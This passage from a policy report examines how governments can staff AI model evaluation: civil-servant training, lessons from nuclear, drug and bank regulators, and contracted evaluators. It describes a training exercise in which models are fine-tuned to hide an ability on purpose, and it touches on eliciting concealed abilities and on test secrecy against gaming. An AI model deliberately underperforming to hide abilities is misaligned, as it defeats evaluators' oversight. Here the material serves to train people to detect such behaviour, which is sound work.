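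Studies from other fields disagree about which part of research judgement is hardest for models. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models designed studies better than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in four fields went on to publish, and found that the models identified the right general directions but rarely the concrete approaches. *IdeaTaste* rewards a model for matching what humans did, so an original and better approach would count against it. But blinded experts also gave their lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper.

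Judging a company's risk report is more like TASTE than TasteVal, because the official gets no score showing that a judgement was wrong. A model could still draft questions for the company and search thousands of pages of logs for odd behaviour, but a person should decide whether the company's tests could have found the problem. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly leaves threat models, new metrics and surprising results to human researchers.

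The government also has to choose whose model to use to interpret the logs. The strongest models come from the companies it is testing, so a finding about Anthropic's model could depend on how another Anthropic model interprets the logs. A rival's model would avoid that, though its maker might gain from a bad result. An open-weight model on the government's own computers would be the most independent choice, but the evaluator would then rely on a weaker model to check a stronger one.

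## Training career civil servants to evaluate AI models

Software and AI agents can do much of the routine work of testing AI models, but a government still needs people who can judge the results, and it could train some of its permanent staff to do this. Most have never worked for an AI company, so they have no former colleagues there to protect and no unvested stock to lose.

Governments already run a lot of AI training, but "AI skills" can mean three different abilities. An official who uses AI might ask a chatbot to summarise the replies to a public consultation, then check the summary. An official who buys and oversees AI might choose the chatbot, write the contract and ask the supplier for evidence that it works. An official who tests frontier models might try to get an unreleased model to carry out a cyberattack and, if it failed, work out whether the model lacked the ability or the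 test was badly set up. Most government courses teach people to use AI or to buy it.

### What the existing courses teach

Courses on using AI reach the most people. In India, more than 17 million government employees had accounts on the state's online learning platform by July 2026, and it offered 218 courses on AI and other new technologies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* (2026). Many of these employees may never have taken an AI course. In the United States, OPM's *2026 AI Training* covers basic knowledge and responsible use, in modules that any agency can download. Britain's new National School of Government will offer AI training to all civil servants, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minister launches new campus for National School of Government* (2026). Even people who might make good evaluators often learn only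 to use AI. For example, the University of Exeter helped create a programme that teaches the British government's social researchers to use it in their own work.

Other courses are for officials who buy AI or make policy about it. An American series in autumn 2024 had separate tracks on procurement, leadership and technical knowledge, and more than 14,000 people registered (GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024)). Participants reported 92 per cent satisfaction, which doesn't measure what they could do afterwards. Imperial College London's *AI Fundamentals 2025* (2025) describes a course for British officials who work on AI regulation, strategy or systems. The course covers fine-tuning, alignment and the security of AI systems. It would be a useful start for an evaluator, though Imperial's stated aim is to produce an "expert customer". Imperial also runs a nine-month fellowship in which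 twenty senior civil servants from sixteen departments each worked on a research project with an academic mentor (Imperial Policy Forum's *Empowering civil service leaders to harness AI’s potential*).

Britain's AI Accelerator comes closest to training evaluators. In its first round, 25 government data scientists spent 12 weeks training as machine-learning engineers, according to Computer Weekly's *Government sends data scientists to AI school*. *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026) reports 49 graduates in the first year. The second group's final projects covered chatbots, language models, machine learning and systems that look up documents before answering. Graduates learn much of the programming that an evaluator needs, but they practise building systems for government rather than finding hidden abilities in someone else's model.

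AISI has also trained other civil servants. Peter Wallich, a former adviser there who developed a course with a colleague, said the course had reached more than 400 of them (GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*). It was meant to give them a basic understanding of what frontier models can do.

The organisers of these courses do not report that any graduate went on to test frontier models. An older British scheme created a pool of in-house specialists, but their job was to advise departments on using AI. *What the first Emerging Technology Development Programme graduates learned* (2019) reports that 19 civil servants with technical backgrounds finished the scheme's ten-week course on AI and machine learning that year and joined the pool. Medicines and financial regulators may have career staff who learned to check AI products in their own sectors.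 That would be encouraging, but checking a diagnostic tool against patient records takes much less elicitation than testing a frontier model. There is therefore little evidence that career officials can become frontier evaluators, and any timetable for training them is an estimate.

### What audit offices found

Governments often do not know which staff have the right skills. *Government workforce planning* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, says that departments typically have poor information about skills and often focus on headcount and location instead. Mian (2026), the most senior civil servant in AISI's parent department, admitted in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the government has no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills.

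The British government's main target is for digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10 per cent of the civil service by 2030, compared with about 5 per cent now. The civil service employs 555,000 people, so if it stays the same size, it will need about 28,000 more specialists. A team of 30 evaluators would be about a thousandth of that increase, so the government could meet its target without training any. But the National Audit Office lists "model assurance", broadly checking that a model works as intended, among the new skills that government will need. It also warns that large technology companies often know far more than the officials who negotiate with them.

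American auditors found similar problems. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that the agencies were not systematically recording what they learned, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that staff cuts at the IRS, the tax agency, had left too few skilled people to support or develop AI tools, and that the IRS had no workforce plan for the AI skills it needed.

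The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) recommends that Congress require agencies to list the AI skills and positions they will need over the next two years. That would help with planning, but an agency that wants ten trainee evaluators can advertise the places internally and give applicants a practical task without waiting for Congress.

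### Choosing and teaching the trainees

Agencies could test applicants by giving them 50 of a model's answers, some of them wrongly graded, and asking which results they would trust and why. This would probably reveal more than an ordinary interview. Wallich told GovInsider that standardised interview panels and name-blind recruitment can make unusual technical talent harder to identify. American rules are moving towards practical tests. OPM has dropped degree requirements for technology staff and wants formal assessments to replace applicants' own claims about their skills, according to a Nextgov/FCW story reposted by beSpacific.

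Several kinds of career official could make good evaluators. The times below are estimates for full-time trainees who work beside experienced evaluators.

| Background | Already useful for | Hardest thing to learn | Time until they can run a routine test unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician or social researcher | Choosing questions, checking graders, measuring uncertainty | Writing and debugging the software that runs an AI agent | About 12 months |
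| Security tester | Building cyber tasks, securing sandboxes, reading attack logs | Statistics, and how prompts and tools change a score | About 9 months |
| Software engineer | Building and running tests | What attackers want and lack | About 9 months |
| Inspector | Demanding records, questioning staff, noticing gaps in an account | Programming and machine learning | 18 months or more |

A security tester could help with a cyber evaluation much sooner than this, but would still need a colleague to check the statistics. Many inspectors would be more useful questioning companies about their tests than learning to program.

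Teaching might take three months, about as long as the AI Accelerator. Trainees would learn how companies train and fine-tune models, how to use Inspect, and how to calculate the uncertainty in a score. They would also need some experience of how training changes a model. For example, each trainee could fine-tune a small open-weight model to answer certain questions badly on purpose, then swap models with a colleague and try to recover the hidden ability. This would not replicate work on a frontier training run, but it would teach trainees not to accept a low score too quickly.

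Supervised work on real evaluations would take another six to nine months. A trainee could start by reading logs and checking grades, then build tasks, and only then try elicitation on an unreleased model. Having two trainees run the same test separately and explain any difference between their results would help. Learning to elicit the full ability of an unfamiliar model, and to defend the result to its developer, would probably take at least another year.

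These estimates may be too optimistic. A British police recruitment programme assumed that new officers would be half as effective as experienced ones in their first year and fully effective by their third. The National Audit Office found this optimistic, partly because recruits needed time to study and took up their supervisors' time. Britain's tax authority also expects productivity to dip when it takes on new compliance staff, because experienced colleagues have to stop casework to train them.

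### A test of competence

At the end of the supervised period, an agency could ask each trainee to reproduce a published evaluation and see whether the scores match. An open-weight model is best for this, because its developer can't change it between the two runs. The trainee should also use the same version of Inspect as the original evaluators.

The agency has to choose the margin of error carefully. Suppose a model answered 60 per cent of 300 questions correctly in the published test. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 54.5 to 65.5 per cent, but this is too generous for an exam. It allows for the chance that the designers might have picked different questions, and the trainee is using the same ones. Only the randomness in the model's answers should make the two scores differ. If the model always gets the same result on 270 of the questions and has an even chance on the other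 30, the standard error of the difference between two runs is:

√(2 × 30 × 0.25) / 300 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

Two correct runs should therefore usually be within about 2.5 points of each other. A score of 56 per cent would be inside the published interval, but the trainee would probably have set something up differently, such as the grader or the limit on answer length. The examiner can measure a real test's normal variation by running it several times beforehand.

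A test that gives the model few attempts is a poor exam for trainees. Claude Mythos Preview had only ten attempts at AISI's cyber range, so if two trainees repeated the test, one could record one success and the other six, and both results would be consistent with the published score.

Reproducing a score also shows only that a trainee can follow someone else's method. The exam should therefore include logs with planted faults, such as a broken tool or a grader that rejects correct answers. The trainee should also have to improve a weak set-up, which is then scored on separate questions. A good choice of set-up would be an agent that loses its reasoning between calls, as GPT-6 Astra did on the puzzle games. Two weeks should be enough for the whole exam. Experienced evaluators should take it first, because if they fail, the exam is probably flawed.

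### Training compared with lateral hiring

Trained officials can cost less than people hired from AI companies, provided they stay. Suppose an official earns £65,000, the bottom of AISI's technical scale, and trains for a year, taking up a quarter of a senior evaluator's time during that year. If the official then stays for four years, each productive year costs about £115,000 including pension contributions, compared with roughly £167,000 for someone hired from an AI company at the top of the scale. Training becomes the cheaper route once the official has stayed for about a year and a half afterwards. The company hire would also bring experience of large training runs, which the trained official would lack.

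Training evaluators takes long enough that a course could be partly out of date by the time its students finish. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in spring 2026 that frontier cyber abilities were doubling every four months. At that rate, they would grow eightfold during a year of training. Evaluation methods change too, and AISI has recently altered how it secures its evaluations and released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Trainees should work on current models, and qualified evaluators might need about a month a year to catch up. But statistics, careful reading of logs and knowledge of how attackers work will stay useful for much longer.

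AI could also make it harder for beginners to learn. The National Audit Office warns that new recruits get fewer chances to learn on the job as organisations automate more tasks. In an evaluation team, AI agents would probably take over simple tasks, such as checking logs and building tests, that trainees would otherwise practise on. A team might have to keep some of this work for trainees even when an agent could do it faster.

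The biggest limitation is the need for experienced evaluators to supervise the trainees. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so it could take 20 trainees at a time and spend only about 5 per cent of its technical capacity on mentoring. A government with no evaluators would first have to borrow some, perhaps by sending its trainees to AISI for a year. Training therefore works better for expanding a team than for starting one. It also doesn't entirely remove the need for people who have worked at AI companies, because AISI's staff learned some of what they could teach from such colleagues.

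### Keeping people once they are trained

An official who can test frontier models can earn much more at an AI company. Governments already find it hard to keep people with similar skills. The National Audit Office reports, for example, that the British government struggles to recruit and retain enough cyber specialists.

One remedy is a service agreement, under which trainees promise to stay for a set time or repay some of the training cost. This could discourage them from leaving for slightly better-paid jobs, but it is unlikely to stop an AI company from hiring a trainee it wants. In the earlier example, the training year costs the government about £126,000, including the mentor's time. Anthropic spends that much on an average employee in about seven weeks, so it could repay the full amount for a recruit. A long agreement might also put off the best applicants, who have the most to lose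 by signing it.

Specialist career grades would probably help more, because they let people be promoted for technical work without becoming managers. Wallich said rigid promotion structures in the British civil service can frustrate staff. In the United States, the chair of a House subcommittee said at a January 2024 hearing that the Office of Personnel Management had not created a job category for AI three years after Congress told it to, MeriTalk reported.

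In Britain, 36 organisations have adopted the government's pay framework for digital specialists, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). Mian plans to reform the framework by the end of the 2026–27 financial year to make specialist digital and AI jobs more competitive, but each department decides whether to use it. A department that trains an evaluator without raising their pay might lose them to AISI, which pays more, though the government would keep the expertise.

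Governments also push trained people out. The IRS lost about 40 per cent of its IT staff in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). OPM, which would have to design any new federal career grade, lost 35 per cent of its own staff between December 2024 and March 2026 (GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026)). A service agreement could protect a trainee's post from staff cuts for as long as the trainee has promised to stay. Mian has suggested exempting some early-career digital programmes from Britain's headcount limits, and the same exemption could cover trainee evaluators.

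## How nuclear, drug and financial regulators built scientific staff

Older regulators have had to train specialists to oversee industries that pay better than government. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and several agencies supervise banks. Each took years to build its expertise, and all have faced staff cuts since the start of 2025.

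| Question | Nuclear | Drugs | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the first experts come from? | The agency that also promoted nuclear power | Government chemistry, later medicine and pharmacology | Mostly banking and accounting |
| How do they train? | Courses, control-room simulators, supervised inspections, an oral exam | A medical or science degree, then supervised reviews | Courses, supervised examinations, a commissioning test |
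| Who pays? | Mostly the companies, through fees | Companies and taxpayers | Banks, or the Federal Reserve's own income |
| How long did it take? | Seven years to put inspectors at every operating plant | Twelve years to nearly double the review staff | Three to five years for each examiner |
| What went wrong? | Trained staff leave for industry | Fees raised doubts about independence | Supervisors found problems but acted too slowly |

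### The NRC's inherited staff

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) got its first experts from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power since the 1950s. The AEC separated the two jobs gradually. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under their own director, and two years later it moved them to a different town. By the early 1970s critics were comparing the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, according to the NRC's own history. The NRC opened on 19 January 1975, three months after President Ford signed the law that split the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

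The regulatory staff mostly continued the same licensing and rule-making. But the NRC now had the final say on safety, so officials whose job was to develop nuclear power could no longer easily overrule them. This is mildly encouraging for governments that hire lab alumni, because it suggests that people who learned their jobs alongside an industry's promoters can regulate it once they report to someone else. The parallel is loose, though, because AEC staff moved from one government job to another and did not have to choose between a public salary and valuable company stock.

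The AEC also brought in Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to direct a study it commissioned in 1972 on how likely a severe reactor accident was. The final report, published in 1975, concluded that the risks were very small compared with those from fires, dam failures or hurricanes. Critics replied that the report missed many of the ways an accident could start and that its data did not support the executive summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of that summary.

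Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. Regulators and companies had plenty of expertise, but they had mostly focused it on a different accident, a break in a large pipe. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC then set up an office to study operating records from all the plants. An AI regulator could start studying incident reports much earlier than the NRC did.

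### Posting inspectors at reactors

NRC inspectors used to travel to reactors from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). In a trial that began in June 1974, two inspectors lived near reactors and covered four sites between them. The commissioners approved the idea in 1977, and the first 20 resident inspectors started work in 1978.

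The programme grew more slowly than planned. The NRC wanted 49 inspectors on site by September 1979 but had 40, partly because some staff had been diverted to the response to Three Mile Island. It aimed to have 157 a year later, but in November 1979 it had 57 in place and another 60 chosen. By 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. That was seven years after the trial began, even though the accident had made the work more urgent.

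Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers about safety concerns. The NRC recruits some of them from the Navy's nuclear programme, some from the nuclear industry and some straight from college. It handles their ties to the industry through rules of conduct. Inspectors must disclose any earlier relationship with plant staff, and the NRC discourages them from attending social events with them. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years. The limit used to be five years, and the NRC (1997) planned the longer stay as a pilot while it looked for a balance between objectivity and experience.

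### How an inspector qualifies

New safety requirements after the Three Mile Island accident led companies to hire more nuclear engineers just as universities were producing fewer, and the NRC had to compete for them. It gave its own staff more simulator training and paid for master's degrees in subjects such as safety management, according to an NRC account of its response. Its training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, has simulators that, according to GAO, model the control rooms of different plant designs. Trainees can use them to see how a plant behaves in accidents that few inspectors will ever witness.

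The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) describes how NRC staff qualify today. Trainees study on their own, take classes and train on the job, then usually take an oral exam. For resident inspectors, a board of at least three people asks the trainee to apply what they have learned to situations they are likely to face. Anyone who falls short does more work on their weak areas. Resident inspectors also take refresher training every three years on the type of reactor they cover.

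The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has separate qualification programmes for reactor inspectors, fuel-facility inspectors, licence reviewers and others, so nobody has to master the whole field before starting useful work. Some experienced recruits can qualify faster if a manager confirms that they already have the knowledge. The process is still slow, and inspectors who check that no nuclear material is missing can need more than two years to qualify.

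An agency also has to track who has qualified. The auditors looked for the records of 148 people whose jobs required a qualification. They obtained records for 100, another 41 were still in training, and the NRC could not produce any for the remaining seven. An inquiry in 2023 had found that resident inspectors in one region were inspecting spent fuel storage without the proper qualification. The NRC had earlier eliminated many of the training coordinators who monitored qualifications. An AI testing centre with 30 staff could keep such records in a spreadsheet, but it should decide early which tests unqualified staff may not run alone.

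### Repeating a company's calculations

A company that wants to run a reactor must calculate what would happen in an accident, such as how hot the fuel would get if a cooling pipe broke. The NRC can repeat the calculation with its own software. Suppose the company finds that the metal around the fuel would reach 1,900°F and the NRC gets 2,150°F. Both are below the legal limit of 2,200°F, but reviewers can see from the gap that the two calculations rest on different assumptions, and they can ask the company to justify its own. They can also change one input at a time to see which ones affect the result most. The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* explains that this helps its staff focus their reviews.

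The NRC's research office combines its own staff with contractors, universities and national laboratories to develop the software and data for this work, according to an NRC survey of its research. Sandia, a national laboratory, developed MELCOR, a program that models how a severe accident unfolds. *Independent assessment of MELCOR as a severe accident thermal-hydraulic/source term analysis tool* describes how the NRC then had another laboratory, Brookhaven, check the program. A government could do the same with AI tests by paying one outside team to build a test and another to look for faults in it.

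### Nuclear fees and the cuts since 2025

Nuclear companies pay for most of the NRC. Under the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency must recover $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget in fees, or about 84 per cent. Roughly $188 million of the fees comes from charges for specific reviews and inspections, and the rest from annual fees. The NRC bills its specialists' time at $337 an hour, including overheads. A specialist does about 1,481 hours of direct work a year, so each one costs the companies around $499,000 a year. This is almost the same as the earlier rough estimate for a year of a national laboratory scientist's time.

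The fees did not prevent staff losses. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to shrink but allowed growth in areas such as licensing new reactors. The agency was already missing its recruitment goals (Government Executive, 2025). GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 people in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. Between January and March 2026 the NRC hired ten people and lost 173.

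The order also directed the NRC to cap its fees for many reviews, starting in August 2026. Once a review reaches the cap, the NRC cannot bill the applicant for more hours, so an unusually careful review could cost the agency money. According to a December 2025 report by the NRC's inspector general, another provision reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that independently reviews safety questions, to the minimum its legal duties require.

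Inspections have also shrunk. The NRC (2026) expects changes in March 2026 to cut routine inspection hours by about 38 per cent, although each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors. The NRC (2026) also announced that a vote in April approved security inspections that use about half the earlier resources. The agency attributes these changes partly to the industry's good safety record and its own long experience. That may be right, but the agency would have struggled to keep up the old schedule after losing 500 people.

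Pay is a longer-running problem. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* explains that the agency often recruits well at entry level and invests heavily in training, but finds staff harder to keep as they approach "peak external market value". The share of staff leaving rose from 7.6 per cent in 2024 to 12.4 per cent in 2025. In July 2024 Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. GAO found that two years later the agency had used them only to give $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. Officials had wanted to finish a reorganisation and a workforce plan before using the rest. Special pay powers from Congress would help a testing centre only if it used them.

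### Drug reviewers and the law that doubled their number

The FDA's scientific staff began with government chemists who tested food and medicines. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and a 1962 law required them to show that it worked. The agency therefore needed doctors, pharmacologists and statisticians, whom universities and hospitals were already training.

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in 1960 and soon received an application to sell thalidomide. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more, and the application was still pending when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. She did not need experience working for the manufacturer to see what was missing. But the company had to wait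 for her answer, whereas an AI company in the United States can generally release a model while an evaluator is still asking questions.

After 1962 the FDA also had to recheck the drugs it had approved on safety evidence alone. It turned to the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels of outside specialists judged more than 3,000 products in about three years. The academics did a large, well-defined job that permanent staff could then finish. The FDA still leaves most testing to drug companies, which run the trials and hand over the data. The agency's statisticians often repeat the analysis.

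By the 1980s the FDA did not have enough reviewers, and companies complained about the wait. The agency had doubted for decades that charging companies fees was wise or practical, according to a history by Woodcock and Junod. Companies would accept fees only if they were reasonable and went entirely to improving reviews, and if the FDA promised to meet targets for speed, according to the biotechnology trade group BIO (2026). Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act on those terms in 1992.

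| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who review new drugs, full-time equivalent | 1,277 (1992) | 2,503 (2004) |
| Time for a standard application | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Time for a priority application | 20 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |

The staffing figures come from an FDA white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, and the times from HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* (2002), which reported on a GAO audit. In that audit, *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), GAO credited the fees with paying for more reviewers and getting new drugs to patients sooner. By the time of the white paper, fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs, and the share has grown since. The FDA may collect the fees only if its funding from Congress stays above a set floor, so Congress can't simply replace public money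 with company money.

Even after the FDA added posts, GAO found that most kinds of scientist involved in drug review were leaving the agency faster than their counterparts were leaving other public health agencies. Congress addressed pay much later, in a 2016 law that let the FDA hire some scientists outside the normal rules and pay them up to the president's salary, $400,000. The agency has also used fellowships to bring in younger scientists for two years of training and research.

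### Whether fees bought speed at the cost of independence

A drug company pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot choose its reviewer. But the industry negotiates review targets with the agency every five years, and critics worry that depending on the fees gives the agency a reason to keep companies satisfied. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008) reported a general view that the law had succeeded, but noted that questions about conflicts of interest returned at each renewal.

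The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that the FDA withdrew a larger share of new drugs for safety reasons after the law than before it, but the size of the increase depended on which years it compared. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. If Carpenter and colleagues were right, the deadlines did more harm than the fees, and an AI regulator funded by fees could avoid some of the danger by not promising companies an answer within a few weeks.

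Fees can also shift an agency's effort towards the work that companies want done. The FDA's other activities received a smaller share of its budget after 1992, and for the first ten years it could not spend the fees on monitoring the side effects of drugs already on sale. Congress loosened that rule in 2002 and again in 2007. A law that charged AI companies for testing should let the regulator spend the money on models already in use, especially since people keep finding new ways to get past their safeguards.

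In 2025 the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it would spare drug reviewers, but many of their support staff lost their jobs. The current fee programme ends in September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*, so the new Congress will have to renew it by the end of that month.

### Bank examiners and their pay

Three federal agencies examine most American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve. The OCC has used examiners since the 1860s. At first each bank paid the examiner a fee for the visit, which rewarded examiners for working quickly. A 1913 law gave them salaries. Banks still fund the OCC, but they now pay the agency instead of the examiners.

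A new bank examiner typically has a degree in finance, accounting or economics. Trainees take courses, work on real examinations beside senior colleagues and pass a test to earn a commission, which qualifies them to lead an examination. This takes three to five years, so a bank regulator that decides to expand has to wait years for the benefit.

The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s showed how expensive that wait can be. Savings and loans, which mainly financed housing, were getting into trouble while federal limits on pay and headcount left their regulator short of examiners. In 1985 the regulator moved its examiners to the regional Federal Home Loan Banks, where the limits did not apply. It roughly doubled the number of examiners within about two years, but many of the lenders were already insolvent by then.

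The 1989 rescue law let the OCC and several other financial regulators set pay outside the general federal scale. It also directed them to keep their pay comparable, to discourage them from poaching one another's staff. AISI and the EU AI Office might benefit from a similar arrangement, since AISI has already hired at least two people from Brussels.

### The Federal Reserve's own stress-test models

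In early 2009 the Federal Reserve had to judge whether the 19 largest American banks could survive a deeper recession. It did not yet have a full set of models for this. The banks estimated their own losses, and more than 150 examiners, economists and other officials challenged the estimates. By 2012 the Fed was projecting the losses with its own models.

The method has changed in detail since then but still works much the same way. Banks send the Fed data on their loans and investments in a standard format. The Fed invents a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and share prices, and uses its models to estimate how much each bank would lose and how much capital would remain. The result helps set how much capital the bank must hold. Many of the people who build the models are economists from university doctoral programmes, so the Fed could get the main skill it needed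 without hiring from the banks.

The Fed kept parts of its stress-test models secret so that banks could not rearrange their investments to do well on the test without becoming safer. Banks objected that they could not check a calculation that cost them money, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models in full and invite comments. The NSA's hacking benchmark raises the same difficulty, because keeping it secret makes it harder both to game and to check.

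Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had good models and trained examiners. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed's own review concluded that supervisors had not grasped how serious the problems were and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI regulator should therefore decide in advance what it will do if a developer leaves a serious finding unresolved.

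Bank regulators have been cutting staff too. In April 2025 the FDIC planned to cut about 1,250 jobs, a fifth of its staff. In October the Fed's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced that the supervision division in Washington would shrink by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. Neither agency relies on annual appropriations from Congress, so independent funding did not prevent these cuts either.

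### What an AI regulator could copy

AI companies could easily afford fees. Representative Obernolte's proposed budget of $100 million for the American testing centre would cost each of five companies $20 million a year, little more than Anthropic spends on staff in a day. But a regulator with so few payers could become too dependent on each one. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank that failed in 2008, had supplied more than a tenth of its regulator's revenue, and some lenders switched regulators to get easier treatment. Congress later abolished that regulator. The law should therefore set a formula for AI companies' fees and prevent companies from avoiding them by choosing another supervisor.

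Testing bodies already run their own tests, such as AISI's cyber range, much as the NRC runs its own calculations. They could also adopt a standard data format, as the Fed has. If developers had to submit the complete logs of their safety tests in one format, such as Inspect's, a regulator could rescore them with its own grader and check whether the company's conclusion held. This would be much cheaper than rerunning every test, but it would not reveal whether the company had set up a test badly.

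Formal qualification would work best one task at a time, with one oral exam before a trainee runs cyber tests alone and another before the trainee leads elicitation. A refresher every three years would be too infrequent for AI, so evaluators might have to requalify annually.

Resident inspectors may be the most promising idea. METR's six employees inside Anthropic already do something similar, but Anthropic can end the arrangement. Two government residents at each of five companies would cost about $5 million a year at the NRC's rates. They could read internal test results as they appeared and hear concerns from staff who would never write to a regulator. But they would also grow friendly with company staff. Reviewers of the New York Fed's supervision after the financial crisis found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks. A government should move its residents between companies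 every year or two and, for some time afterwards, bar them from taking a job at any company they have watched.

### Where AI differs from reactors, drugs and banks

The most obvious difference is that AI changes much faster. The physics in MELCOR does not change, so the NRC can keep improving the same program for decades. AI changes too quickly for that, or for evaluators to take two years to qualify, as some nuclear inspectors do.

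Drug, financial and nuclear regulators could draw on medical schools, economics departments and the Navy, which produced large numbers of specialists who had never worked for a drug company, a bank or a power utility. AI has no comparable source of people who have trained a frontier model. Even the NRC, with a much larger pool of candidates, recruits some inspectors from the nuclear industry.

All three kinds of regulator also have power over whether or how a company operates. The NRC can refuse a licence, the FDA can reject a drug, and bank supervisors can restrict a bank's business. This power makes companies hand over data, pay fees and answer follow-up questions, and it gives reviewers time to learn. The British and American testing centres have no such power, so even if they copied the NRC's entire training programme, a company could still release its model before their experts had seen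 it.

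## Contracting independent evaluators

The NRC got its accident software from one national laboratory and had another check it. A government can buy AI evaluations in a similar way, from non-profits and companies that test models. It can get a team within months without fitting anyone into a civil service pay scale. But many of these evaluators employ former AI company staff, and the government still has to judge whether their work is any good.

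### The EU's €9 million tender

In 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for €9.08 million of work on the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms, such as damage to democracy. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post urging safety groups to bid, lists the cyber lot at €2 million and the CBRN and loss-of-control lots at €1.8 million each.

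Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how each harm could happen, help set thresholds, and build tests that stay private to the Commission. Outsiders can do most of this work well without having trained a frontier model.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, leads the team that won the CBRN lot. It will also assess frontier models, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, which is developing the biological tests, had already won a contract from CAISI for similar work (SecureBio, 2026). Because SecureBio is American and the AI Office's own staff must be EU citizens, the tender gave the office access to people it would have struggled to hire. Consultancies can win this work too. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) describes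 a project under the social-harms lot.

The sums are small for the number of risks. If a specialist costs €250,000 a year, which is a guess, the whole tender would pay for about 36 person-years of work. The AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 people, so it does more than that in a year. The CBRN lot would pay for about seven person-years, shared among at least six organisations.

Bidding closed on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, and winners announced their contracts in early February 2026. At more than five months from deadline to announcement, the tender was probably no faster than hiring one person, but it brought in several teams at once, six months before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

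### Contracts and grants

A contract works best when the agency can describe what it wants. AISI, for example, bought an outside review of its own risk assessment methods for about £64,000. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's notice, *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*, gives technical quality a weighting of 100, and the lowest and highest offers were less than £460 apart. The bidders probably knew the budget and competed on quality. Competition on quality makes sense for evaluations because a cheap test can miss a dangerous ability and make the model look harmless.

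A British department can sometimes award a contract without a competition if only one organisation seems able to do the job, but it must publish a notice first. AISI did this in 2025 when it needed an organisation to recruit experts for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on AI risks. The first notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), appeared on 23 April and the award notice on 19 May. Awarding a contract this way is much faster than running a tender, but the department has no rival bids to compare.

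Grants suit open questions, such as how to detect that a model is hiding an ability. The researchers choose the method and usually keep the rights to what they produce. AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025 with £5 million, offered up to £200,000 per project. An agency that needs a finished test by a certain date would do better with a contract.

### DualChem, a test built without payment

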